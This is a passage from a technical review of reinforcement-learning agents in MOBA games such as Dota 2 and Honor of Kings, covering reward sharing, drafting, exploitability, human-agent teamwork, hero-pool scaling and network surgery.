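Even in 1v1, a lower win rate with a new hero doesn't prove that the agent has failed to transfer its skill. Some heroes are simply weaker against a given opponent. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a specialist, an agent trained on the new pairing. Let W(π, h, g) be the win rate of policy π when it controls hero h against opponent hero g. The loss from imperfect transfer is then

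W(specialist, h, g) − W(transferred agent, h, g)

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games with its original hero and 50% with a new one, while a specialist wins 60% with the new one. The agent's win rate fell by 40 points, but only 10 of them reflect poor transfer. The other 30 come from a harder match-up.

Changing the opponent hero causes another problem when the opponent is the behaviour-tree bot. The game's developers wrote different rules for each hero, so changing the hero also changes the program, which may be better or worse written. Testing the specialist and the transferred agent against the same bot also solves this problem.

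The choice of opponent can also distort the results. Wei and colleagues trained model A against the behaviour-tree bot, then trained model B against a frozen copy of A.

| Match | Win rate of the first-named side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A against the bot | 91% | 3 points |
| Model B against model A | 100% | 0 points |
| Model B against the bot | 81% | 25 points |

They conclude that B had learned to exploit A's weaknesses and was the worse player overall. They recommend Elo ratings, which combine results against many opponents, and report ratings of 2,372 for A, 1,186 for B and 0 for the bot. These matches don't establish that B was worse, though it is plausible. B beat both of its opponents, and its results against the bot varied so much that the gap between 81% and 91% could be due to chance. These three results alone should put B first, so the published ratings must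 reflect other matches or the order in which the agents played. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the win rate for every pairing.

### Is 1v1 still a MOBA?

Critics can object that 1v1 leaves out most of what makes a MOBA distinctive. Irpan argued in 2017 that 1v1 depends much more on fine control of a character, which he expected reinforcement learning to manage, and that the larger strategy would be the hard part. The player's essay adds that almost every useful action in 1v1 brings an immediate benefit, whereas in 5v5 a hero may give up gold to protect a teammate or to set up a kill 30 seconds later. Sidor made a similar point when he called 5v5 "one giant exploit". Appearing where opponents don't expect you, which is a trick in 1v1, is ordinary play in 5v5.

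The objection holds for teamwork and roles, and mostly for fog, so a 1v1 result doesn't show that an agent has mastered the whole game. But a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can handle a new hero has good reason to leave teammates out, as Honor of Kings Arena does. Failure in 1v1 is also stronger evidence about team play than success is. An agent that can't cope with a new hero on its own will probably struggle in a team too, although good teammates might hide the problem, while one that succeeds alone may still fail in a team because it has never had to cooperate.

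Methods developed in 1v1 have carried over to the full game. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with the randomisation written for the 1v1 bot and a larger version of the same training system. OpenAI Five beat OG 20 months after the 1v1 bot beat Dendi. Tencent used dual-clip PPO in its 1v1 agent and then in its 5v5 agent.

Researchers still use 1v1 for questions that don't involve teamwork. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded games. The researchers chose 1v1 because earlier offline methods had rarely been tested on a task with so many possible actions. Their method learned faster than two existing methods and won more games against the behaviour-tree bot than either did. Tencent has also run research competitions on the 1v1 environment.

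In 2024, Qu and colleagues released recorded games from both 1v1 and 3v3, along with tests in each mode for unfamiliar heroes, unfamiliar opponents and opponents of a different skill level. Researchers can therefore try the same learning method with and without teammates and check whether their 1v1 findings hold in 3v3.

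## Teammates and opponents

When a team of five wins, a shared reward goes to all five heroes, including any that played badly, so training encourages the bad play along with the good. Rewarding each hero only for its own actions gives clearer feedback, but it also gives heroes a reason to compete with their teammates for gold.

### Sharing rewards within a team

OpenAI mixed the two arrangements using a setting it called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes on its team, then training gives hero i

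rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose a support hero dies protecting a teammate, who then collects 500 gold. At OpenAI's rates, the support loses 1 point for dying and the teammate gains 3 points for the gold. Ignoring everything else, the team's average is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate who collects the gold | 3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Support who dies | −1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
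| Each of the other three | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The team's total is 2 points for any value of τ, but the support's share is −1 + 1.4τ, so the support gains from the sacrifice only if τ is above about 0.71.

A high τ also makes rewards noisier. In the last column, three heroes receive 0.4 points for something they had no part in. If the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the part of a hero's reward that comes from teammates varies twice as much as the part it earned when τ = 1. When τ = 0.5, the part from teammates varies a third as much as the part the hero earned.

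Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in small training runs. Up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, the agent with τ = 0 learned fastest. The agents with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the one with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. They expect τ = 1 to be best later on, because it rewards what the designers want, but these runs covered only early training. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five. The second agent, which beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, was trained with τ no higher than 0.8, so complete sharing was not necessary.

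The value of τ may also affect how an agent copes with a new item. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. The second agent got worse when it could buy this item, but OpenAI Five did not. Berner and colleagues suspect that this was because OpenAI Five encountered the item only after τ had reached 1, but they didn't test this.

Without the subtraction of the enemy team's average reward, self-play could settle into a truce. Both sides use the same policy, so they could learn to leave each other alone and collect gold in peace. If every hero earned 3 points this way, the subtraction would leave each of them with 0. With team averages r̄_A and r̄_B, the two teams' totals become

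5(r̄_A − r̄_B) and 5(r̄_B − r̄_A)

which always add up to zero. Team spirit does not interfere with this, because it moves reward around within a team without changing the average.

### One network controls five heroes

OpenAI Five's five copies of the network had identical parameters and nearly identical observations but had to act differently, so each also received a list of numbers describing the hero it controlled. This let the network, in the same fight, shoot from a distance as Sniper and block the enemy's path as Earthshaker. Each copy also had a separate memory, which could lead it to act differently.

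OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the copies had no explicit communication channel. They could coordinate without one because they saw the same events and had trained with teammates that followed the same policy, which made those teammates predictable.

The final version let a little information pass between the copies. Before the LSTM, the network took the first quarter of each copy's processed input, found the largest value in each position across the five copies, and gave the result to all of them. Berner and colleagues added this step so that a copy could respond to the few inputs that only a teammate's copy received, such as the teammate's previous action. They didn't test whether it made a difference.

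The small networks that predicted which heroes would help destroy a building give some evidence of coordination. In several attacks during the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes rose and all five took part. In a few others, the predictions left out one or two heroes, and the replay shows that those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

### Did roles emerge?

At one stage of training, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought any opponents who came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. OpenAI introduced its penalty for straying from an assigned lane to prevent this. When Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found little benefit from the assignments, so the agent might have learned to spread out anyway.

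In June 2018, the agent often gave up its own safe lane, where its heroes could collect gold with the least risk, to control the enemy's. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz told OpenAI that he had learned it after eight years of play, and described the agent as "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

Early versions of the agent gave support heroes plenty of gold and relied on large group fights. These versions either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later versions concentrated gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when they were behind. The final agent still moved its heroes between parts of the map much more often than people do.

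Some division of labour emerged without OpenAI rewarding the team for giving one hero more gold than another. But scripts supplied part of each role. They bought each hero's items and used the network's prediction of which heroes would end up poorest to decide who should buy items for the whole team, such as wards. Human teams also usually give this job to their poorest heroes.

Berner and colleagues say the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously, and they draw on players' comments to describe it. They don't report whether the same hero took on different roles in different teams. A researcher could test this by placing one hero in many line-ups and measuring its share of the team's gold and where it spent its time.

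Human teams in Honor of Kings usually open with a marksman in the bottom lane, a mage in the middle and a warrior at the top, but *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Tencent's 5v5 agent rarely used this lineup. A professional coach said that copying some of the agent's play had slightly increased his team's gold and experience at certain stages, and that some marksmen turned out to suit the middle lane, though this is only one coach's impression.

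### Drafting

A team can also gain an advantage before the match starts by choosing better heroes. Two teams of five can form

C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

line-ups from OpenAI Five's 17 heroes. OpenAI didn't train a separate agent to choose among them, because its network already predicted the chance of winning. At the start of a match, the heroes are the main thing that varies, so the prediction in the first few frames measures the strength of the line-up. OpenAI calculated it for every line-up and chose heroes by minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply.

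Suppose OpenAI Five has one pick left and the enemy will pick after it. If OpenAI Five takes hero A, its chance of winning will be 72% or 45%, depending on the enemy's reply. If it takes hero B, its chance will be 60% or 55%. Hero A has the higher average, but a good opponent would choose the reply that reduces the chance to 45%, so the minimax choice is B. Working backwards from the last pick in this way gives the best choice at every stage of the draft.

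In the draft for the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The predictor had learned from self-play, so these figures estimated OpenAI Five's chance if both teams used their heroes as it did, rather than its chance against OG. OG later picked Riki, a hero that Berner and colleagues say people play very differently than OpenAI Five does.

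An exhibition in August 2018 suggests how much a bad draft can hurt a team. OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes in the first two games and won each in under 25 minutes. For the third, the audience chose heroes meant to put it at a disadvantage, and it lost (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both its games at The International, where a third party had supplied the line-ups, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). But its opponents there were also much stronger, so the draft may not explain those losses.

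Irpan pointed out that OpenAI's method would not work with all of the game's heroes. Even Tencent's pool of 40 allows 213,610,453,056 line-ups, about 43,600 times as many as 17 heroes do. Tencent therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising drafts in more depth instead of checking them all. At each stage, the standard version of the method tries the hero a with the highest value of

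Q(a) + c√(ln N / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of picking a so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has reached this stage, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for heroes the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't dismiss them too early.

The winner of a match is still unknown when the draft ends, so Tencent trained a network on 30 million self-play matches to predict which team would win based on the ten heroes picked. It then trained another network on 10 million simulated drafts to estimate the value of incomplete drafts, so the search didn't have to simulate every draft to the end.

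Teams drafted by tree search won 86% of 1,000 matches against randomly picked teams, and 68% of 1,000 matches against teams made up of the heroes with the highest individual win rates. The same agent probably played both sides, in which case these gains came from the draft alone. A fair comparison of two agents therefore needs the same line-ups for both, since a better draft could be mistaken for better play.

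### Training against past versions

OpenAI drafted heroes on the assumption that the opponent would play like OpenAI Five. Most training games were also against the current version of OpenAI Five. The other 20% were against older versions, to guard against strategy collapse, in which an agent loses the ability to counter strategies that its latest version no longer uses.

Some old versions make better opponents than others. After every 10 rounds of training, OpenAI added the current agent to a pool and gave it a score q equal to the highest in the pool. It then chose past opponent i with probability

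pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

If the current agent beat that opponent, OpenAI reduced the opponent's score by

η / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of versions in the pool and η is 0.01. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. Let wᵢ be the current agent's chance of beating version i. In each game against a past version, the expected change in qᵢ is the chance of meeting version i, times the chance of beating it, times the reduction:

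−pᵢ × wᵢ × η / (N pᵢ) = −η wᵢ / N

The probability pᵢ cancels out, so a version's score falls faster only if the current agent beats it more reliably. Versions that always lose gradually drop out, leaving those that still win games. Early in training, the agent improved so quickly that only recent versions were worth playing against, but later many more remained useful.

Training against past versions of the agent is a sensible precaution, but Berner and colleagues report no comparison with an agent trained only against its latest version, so the benefit is unknown. The past versions also use only strategies that the agent developed itself. OpenAI tried to widen the range of strategies by varying the heroes, items and starting conditions, but a human team can still try something that no version did.

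### The public Arena

In April 2019, OpenAI held the public Arena to find out whether people could discover such a strategy. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them. OpenAI's count of wins includes abandoned games, some of which ended straight after the draft.

The first team to beat the agent was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game. According to ONE Esports, another team won ten in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking several lanes at once instead of meeting the enemy in a group. *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports nine wins and describes the same approach, in which the team avoided fights and attacked the outer lanes, forcing the agent to defend.

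Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that three other teams won three games in a row. This does not quite match the total of 42 wins, since ten wins for one team, nine in total for the next three and at least one for each of the remaining 25 would make at least 44. But clearly very few teams won repeatedly.

The average win rate hides the most important result. Exploitability depends on the opponent who does best against the agent:

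exploitability of π = the highest win rate that any opponent can achieve against π

An agent can beat 99% of teams and still lose almost every game to a team that knows its weakness. If a typical team had a 1% chance of winning each game, its chance of winning ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. The team that won ten in a row must therefore have been far better than a typical team against this agent, and its consistent use of split-pushing suggests why. The agent did not learn during the event, just as it had not in OpenAI's earlier matches with people, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

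Irpan had predicted before the Arena that someone would find a simple strategy that the agent handled badly. He was right, although almost nobody managed it in the four days available. The Arena therefore shows that OpenAI Five was hard, but not impossible, to exploit. Players might well have found more weaknesses if they had been given several months, or if the successful team had taught its method to others.

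Tencent ran a larger public test from 1 to 5 May 2020 and admitted only highly ranked players. Its 5v5 agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. The published total doesn't show whether the 14,767 human wins were spread among many players or came from a few who had found a weakness.

### Learning more than one strategy

Du and colleagues at Tencent argued that agents were easy to counter because they always played the same way. Tencent's existing agent collected gold first, then fought and attacked towers, whichever heroes it had. To vary its play, the researchers gave it macro-goals, which describe where a hero should go and what it should obtain there in about the next 30 seconds.

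They trained a network on matches by the top 1% of players to predict these goals from the state of the game and the line-up. During a match, the network gives probabilities to different goals and picks one at random according to them, so the agent can follow different plans with the same heroes. The policy receives the goal g as an extra input and earns an extra reward for moving towards it:

|f(sₜ) − g| − |f(sₜ₊₁) − g|

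Here f(s) describes the hero's current position and resources in the same terms as the goal. If the distance to the goal falls from 10 to 7, the hero receives a reward of 3. If the distance rises back to 10, the hero loses 3, so it cannot gain reward by walking back and forth. People supply only the broad plan, and the hero learns how to move and fight through reinforcement learning.

Du and colleagues trained their agent with macro-goals, reviving part of the hierarchical approach that Wu and colleagues had favoured in 2018. They compared this agent with one trained with the same method and resources but without macro-goals. Most of their tests covered all 102 heroes, but their tests of particular line-ups used only about 20.

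| Measure | Without macro-goals | With macro-goals |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of play with one line-up (entropy) | 0.014 | 0.408 |
| Monsters taken near the enemy's side in the first two minutes | 0.000 | 0.658 |
| Win rate against people | 97.77% | 97.81% |

The second row comes from one of the smaller tests, which used a line-up built around a strong assassin. Human players use this line-up to raid the enemy's half of the map, and they took 0.561 monsters there on average. In another line-up, the agent let a marksman collect the gold from two lanes while a support replaced the usual mage. This is better evidence of changing roles than anything OpenAI published, although the agent learned these plans from people.

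The new, varied agent's Elo rating was 312 points higher than the older agent's with one of these line-ups and 560 points higher with the other. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 86% and 96% of games against the older agent, respectively. But the two agents had nearly identical win rates against people, across about 100,000 games in April 2021. The older agent already beat nearly everyone, so there was little room to improve. An average win rate also doesn't show whether the new agent was harder to exploit, which was one of the main reasons for building it. Testing that would have required skilled teams to play each agent repeatedly, to see whether any of them learned to win.

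### Playing with people

After the match with OG, OpenAI showed people playing on the same team as OpenAI Five. The agent had trained only with copies of itself, so playing with people was zero-shot transfer to new teammates. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed it would need special training.

Testers said they felt supported by the agent, learned from it and had fun. The presenter Sheever said that one of its heroes "gave his life for me at some point". These reports show that people enjoyed the games, but not that the agent adapted to its human teammates, since a hero controlled by OpenAI Five might have made the same sacrifice for a hero controlled by another copy of the agent. Packt Hub quotes OpenAI's totals for the Arena, which include 35,466 cooperative games but no win rate for them. Even a win rate would be hard to interpret without knowing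 how the same people did with human teammates.

Tencent later ran controlled studies of teams of humans and AI agents. For *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The players didn't know which kind of agent their teammates were, and they always played against five of Tencent's standard agents.

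Some of the agents could exchange commands with people through the game's signalling system. Each command specified one of 144 regions of the map and lasted for 20 seconds. One version of the agent chose the most valuable command it had received or generated, another chose one at random, and a third kept to its own plans and did not communicate.

| Team | No communication | Random choice of command | Best command chosen |
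|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player and four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player and four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players and three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players and two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Five standard agents would win half their games against five identical ones. Replacing one with a top-1% player reduced the win rate to 42%, and replacing three reduced it to 8%. The human players were weaker than the agents, which probably explains much of this drop. But good communication raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points with the same groups of players, so poor coordination must have contributed too. Choosing commands at random was worse than not communicating, so communication helped only when the agents judged the commands well.

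The gaps are uncertain because each figure for a single player probably comes from only about 100 matches, but all four kinds of team show the same pattern. The agents followed 73% of commands from top-1% players and 61% of those from the other players. Top-1% players followed 75% of one another's commands and 79% of the agents' commands.

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which players chose a high personal score as a goal more often than victory. The researchers therefore trained agents to help a human teammate achieve four goals: a high score, impressive moments, taking part in the action, and collecting resources.

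Adding these goals directly to the agent's reward worked badly. The agent followed its teammate around for the whole match, and the team's win rate fell sharply. The cause was the same problem of credit that team spirit raises: the agent received reward for things its teammate would have done anyway. The researchers solved this by first estimating how much a player would achieve beside an ordinary agent, and then rewarding only the improvement:

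gain = what the player achieves − what the player would normally achieve

If a player would normally earn 5 points and earns 7 with the agent's help, the agent gets credit for 2.

Thirty players then tested the new agent against the ordinary one, again without knowing which was which.

| Players | Teammates | Win rate | Personal score | Impressive moments per game | Share of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
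| Top 1% | Ordinary agents | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 46% |
| Top 1% | Helpful agents | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Top 30% | Ordinary agents | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 41% |
| Top 30% | Helpful agents | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 59% |

The players preferred the helpful agents even though they won slightly less often with them. The win rates are consistent with 150 matches per row, and at that size a drop of four or five points could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the drop is probably real. Players' ratings therefore can't replace a win rate when researchers judge how well an agent works with people.

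## Training one network on many heroes

Researchers use "transfer" for at least four different things in MOBAs, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

| Kind of transfer | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Learns many heroes at the same time with one network | OpenAI Five and its 17 heroes |
| Adding a hero | Starts to practise a new hero after mastering others | OpenAI's attempt to go from 18 heroes to 25 |
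| Carrying over | Continues training in a changed game or with a changed network | OpenAI's "surgery" on its agent |
| Zero-shot transfer | Plays a hero that was absent from training, with no practice | Tests by Wei and colleagues |

In joint training, the agent practises every hero it will play. Unless practice with one hero also improves its play with the others, a network that plays 40 heroes needs as much practice as 40 separate networks combined.

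### OpenAI's hero-pool experiment

In June 2018, OpenAI's 5v5 agent played only one match-up, in which both sides used Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. The following month, OpenAI announced a pool of 18 heroes, and it later reported that the larger pool had slowed training very little.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of pool size more carefully. They trained agents on pools of different sizes, from 5 heroes up to 80, and in every training game they drew each team's five heroes at random from the pool. To keep the comparison fair, they rated all the agents in games that used only the five heroes of the smallest pool. They then calculated a speed factor:

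speed factor = (training the 17-hero agent needs to reach a rating) / (training the other agent needs to reach it)

For 80 heroes, the factor was about 0.8. Berner and colleagues describe this as 20% more training time, but it is 25% more, since 1/0.8 is 1.25.

The 80-hero agent needed only 1.25 times as much training as the 17-hero agent to play the five test heroes equally well, even though it practised them much less often. With a pool of 17, a given hero is on a given team in 5/17 of games, or 29%. With a pool of 80, the share is 5/80, or 6%. The 17-hero agent therefore practised the test heroes 4.7 times as often. If practice with one hero did nothing for the others, the 80-hero agent should have needed about 4.7 times as much training, so most of what it learned at this stage must have carried over between heroes.

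But the experiment covered only early training, when an agent is learning skills that are useful with any hero, such as collecting gold, staying away from towers and fighting beside its team. The details of each hero's abilities probably matter more at professional level, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

The five-hero agent should have learned fastest because it trained on exactly the heroes in the test, but it did very badly for its first 4,000 versions. Berner and colleagues suspect that this run was unstable, but did not investigate. A failure this large makes it harder to trust a difference of about 20% between other runs. The ratings also covered only five heroes, so it is unknown how well the 80-hero agent played the other 75.

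### The attempt to reach 25 heroes

After its defeats at The International in August 2018, OpenAI tried to train its existing agent on more heroes. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that it had spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with these heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota 2 players and was still improving, but not fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI returned to its old pool and removed Lich, whose abilities had changed a lot in a game update, leaving 17 heroes.

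Tencent's 2020 paper *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites this attempt as a case of "degraded AI performance". OpenAI itself reported only that progress was too slow for the deadline.

The attempt seems to conflict with the hero-pool experiment, in which even 80 heroes caused little trouble. The likely explanation is that the experiment tested joint training, where all the heroes start out equally bad and improve together. In the 25-hero attempt, new heroes joined games in which the others were already very good. Suppose that OpenAI drew teams at random from 18 experienced heroes and 7 new ones. The share of teams with no new hero would be

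C(18, 5) / C(25, 5) = 8,568 / 53,130 = 16%

so 84% of teams would have at least one beginner. Many games would depend on which side had more of them, and a beginner that keeps dying has little chance to find out what its abilities are good for.

OpenAI had no time to look for the cause but offered three testable hypotheses. The network may have been too small, the larger hero pool may have needed better matchmaking, or the new heroes may have needed more time to catch up with the old ones.

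Researchers could test whether the network is too small by enlarging it and seeing whether the new heroes improve faster over the same number of games. This hypothesis looks the weakest, because Tencent's 40-hero agent has 17 million parameters, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five, although it plays a different game.

To test the effect of matchmaking, researchers could change only who plays whom, keeping the network and the number of games per hero fixed. For example, they could give both teams the same number of new heroes, or match teams with new heroes against older, weaker versions of the agent. If the new heroes then learned faster, the random line-ups had been slowing them down.

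Researchers can test whether a new hero just needs more training by continuing to train it and recording how many games each hero has played. If the new hero is as good after a million games as the original heroes were after a million, it only needs more practice. If it stops improving at a lower level, more training won't help.

A fourth possibility is that the exploration bonus and learning rate were too low for the agent to learn new heroes quickly. Over the whole project, OpenAI reduced the bonus, which encourages the agent to explore, from 0.01 to 0.001, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Low settings suit an agent that is refining what it already knows. It is unclear which settings OpenAI used during the 25-hero attempt, so this is a guess.

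OpenAI retired the agent from competition after the match with OG. Irpan wrote the next day that a larger hero pool now seemed unlikely. Irpan regretted this because strategies learned with a few heroes may not work in the full game, so people could learn less from watching the agent.

### How surgery works

New heroes were one of many changes made while OpenAI's agent was training. Valve kept updating Dota 2, and OpenAI kept adding items, actions and observations. OpenAI had usually trained each major revision from scratch. But in August 2018, it reported that its current agent contained parameters that had been training since 9 June, across six major revisions. It called the methods that made this possible "surgery".

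One early operation separated ward placement from movement. The network had used a single set of outputs to decide where to move and where to place a ward, and it often seemed to drop wards in the direction it was walking. OpenAI suspected that the outputs had specialised in movement, so it copied them into two identical sets, one for each purpose. The copying itself did not change how the agent played, but it allowed later training to adjust the two sets separately.

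The aim of surgery is that the new network should start out behaving just like the old one. When only the inside of the network changes, Berner and colleagues write this as

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

A small example shows how a network can grow without changing its behaviour. Suppose that one layer turns an input x into y = W₁x, and the next turns y into the output z = W₂y. A semicolon marks the start of a new row:

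W₁ = [1 0; 1 1], W₂ = [2 1]

For the input x = (1, 2), the first layer gives y = (1, 3), and the output is z = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. To add a third unit to the middle layer, OpenAI's method gives it random incoming weights, such as 0.3 and 0.1, and an outgoing weight of zero:

W₁ = [1 0; 1 1; 0.3 0.1], W₂ = [2 1 0]

Now y = (1, 3, 0.5), and the output is z = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0.5 = 5, the same as before. The new unit is active but doesn't affect the output yet, because its outgoing weight is zero. If the unit is useful, training will move that weight away from zero.

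The incoming weights have to be random because, if they were zero too, training would never change any of the unit's weights. The unit's value would always be 0, so changing its outgoing weight would not affect the output. Changing its incoming weights would not affect the output either, because the outgoing weight is zero.

OpenAI added new observations in a similar way, by giving each new input a weight of zero. The old and new networks then receive different inputs in the same situation, so the requirement has to refer to the state of the game, s:

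π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s))

where E is the program that turns the state into a list of inputs.

This method could not double the size of the LSTM, because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself. With zero weights, the new units would all have stayed identical, and random weights of normal size would have disrupted the agent's play. OpenAI instead used small random weights, the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. This increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

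After surgery, OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours so that the training algorithm's running averages could adjust and the supply of games could stabilize. It also had to perform surgery on every stored past version of the agent, since these still served as opponents. Flawed surgery would have made them permanently weaker.

When the game's rules change, the agent may play worse than before, whatever its network does. The old policy often played new versions of Dota 2 well enough that OpenAI could switch to them immediately. Where possible, though, OpenAI introduced changes gradually, as it had with buyback.

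OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, along with many that failed. The one on 27 September 2018, which added support for more heroes, needed only 71,811 new parameters, less than 0.05% of the network. Surgery only preserved existing behaviour, so it could maintain the agent's skill with its old heroes but not give it any with the new ones. Introducing each new hero gradually, in a few games at first, might have helped, but neither OpenAI's post nor Berner and colleagues' paper says whether OpenAI tried this with its 25 heroes.

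### Rerun and the cost of inherited training

To measure the benefits and drawbacks of surgery, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and network. Training began on 18 May 2019 and took about two months. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and needed about a fifth of the computation.

Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries, at two months per restart, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. In practice they would have made fewer changes, so the real saving was smaller. Surgery also ensured that they always had a strong agent on which to test improvements. Some additions, such as rarely used items, matter only in skilled play, so the team could not have judged them with a weak agent.

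But the inherited agent levelled off below the one trained from scratch. It had spent months learning older versions of the game, and it still contained parts of abandoned experiments because OpenAI's methods rarely allowed anything to be removed. Inputs that the agent no longer needed stayed in place, fixed at constant values. While investigating a failed operation, a team member found 128 parameters left over from a long-abandoned experiment with team spirit. With those parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against its unaltered self.

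Surgery may not account for the whole gap. OpenAI also experimented with many training settings on OpenAI Five, some of which it later reversed, whereas Rerun followed a simple schedule based on what had worked. Comparing the two agents therefore can't separate the harm done by old parameters from the harm done by bad settings. That would require repeating the whole series of surgeries with good settings throughout. Keeping old parameters was not always a disadvantage either, since OpenAI Five coped with Divine Rapier and Rerun did not.

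Both agents played the same 17 heroes, so Rerun is only indirect evidence about adding a hero. It does suggest an alternative to the 25-hero attempt: starting again with all 25. Berner and colleagues expected an agent trained this way at Rerun's scale to reach a similar level, but they did not report such a run. At a speed factor of 0.8, training would take two and a half months instead of two.

### Tencent's route to 40 heroes

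Tencent trained an agent on a larger pool of heroes and found random line-ups much more of a problem than OpenAI's experiment suggests. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a three-phase curriculum, which is a planned order of tasks from easy to hard.

In the first phase, Tencent split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Each group formed two fixed teams of five that appeared evenly matched, based on records of human games. A separate network, called a teacher, trained on each group through self-play. Training with fixed teams is far easier than with random line-ups, because each hero always has the same teammates and opponents.

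The second phase used policy distillation to combine the four teachers into one larger network, the student. The student learned by minimising

L = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ H(πᵢ(sₜ), π_θ(sₜ)) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ(sₜ) − V_θᵏ(sₜ))² ]

Here πᵢ is the policy of teacher i, and π_θ is the student's. The second term compares their estimates of future reward, which the networks divide into five categories k, such as farming and attacking turrets. The first term, H, is the cross-entropy between the two policies:

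H(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

The cross-entropy between teacher and student is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher does. If a teacher would attack with probability 0.8 and retreat with probability 0.2, a student that gives each action 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Learning to match the teacher lowers this to 0.50, the lowest possible value for this teacher.

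The distillation was student-driven, meaning that the student played the games and learned what the teachers would do in the positions it reached. These included bad positions caused by its own mistakes. The teachers rarely reach such positions, so the student would not have learned how to recover from them by studying only the teachers' games. The student ended up only slightly weaker than the teachers.

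In the third phase, the student continued ordinary self-play, now using random line-ups from all 40 heroes. Tencent compared the curriculum with training that used random line-ups from the start and the same computing resources.

| Heroes | Method | Teachers | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
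| 40 | Random from the start | – | – | Over 480 hours | Did not converge |
| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

The target was the Elo rating of an agent trained on only ten heroes, all of which were also in the larger pools. After 480 hours, the 40-hero agent without a curriculum was still 400 points below the target. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games.

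OpenAI's small slowdown with 80 heroes and Tencent's failure with 40 are compatible. OpenAI stopped its experiment early in training. Tencent continued until its agents approached professional level, the stage at which Berner and colleagues had warned that a large pool might cause more trouble. The games and networks also differed, so pool size may not be the whole explanation.

Doubling the pool from 20 heroes to 40 multiplied the number of possible line-ups by 4,588 but made the final phase of training only six times as long. The agent must therefore have learned ways of playing that work with many combinations of teammates and opponents, rather than learning each line-up separately.

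Tencent also removed parts of its method one at a time, giving each version the same training time. The agent was weaker without the curriculum, but the test removed the whole curriculum at once, so it's unclear whether the fixed line-ups or the distillation helped more. Two changes to the value function also raised the agent's rating. One split its estimate into the five categories of reward, and the other gave it information during training about enemies hidden by the fog, as in AlphaStar.

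The 20-hero version won all 30 of its matches against professional teams. The 40-hero version won 40 of 42 between 13 February and 30 April 2020, when Tencent encouraged the professionals to pick their best heroes. With so few matches, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 99%, so the two losses don't show that the larger hero pool weakened the agent.

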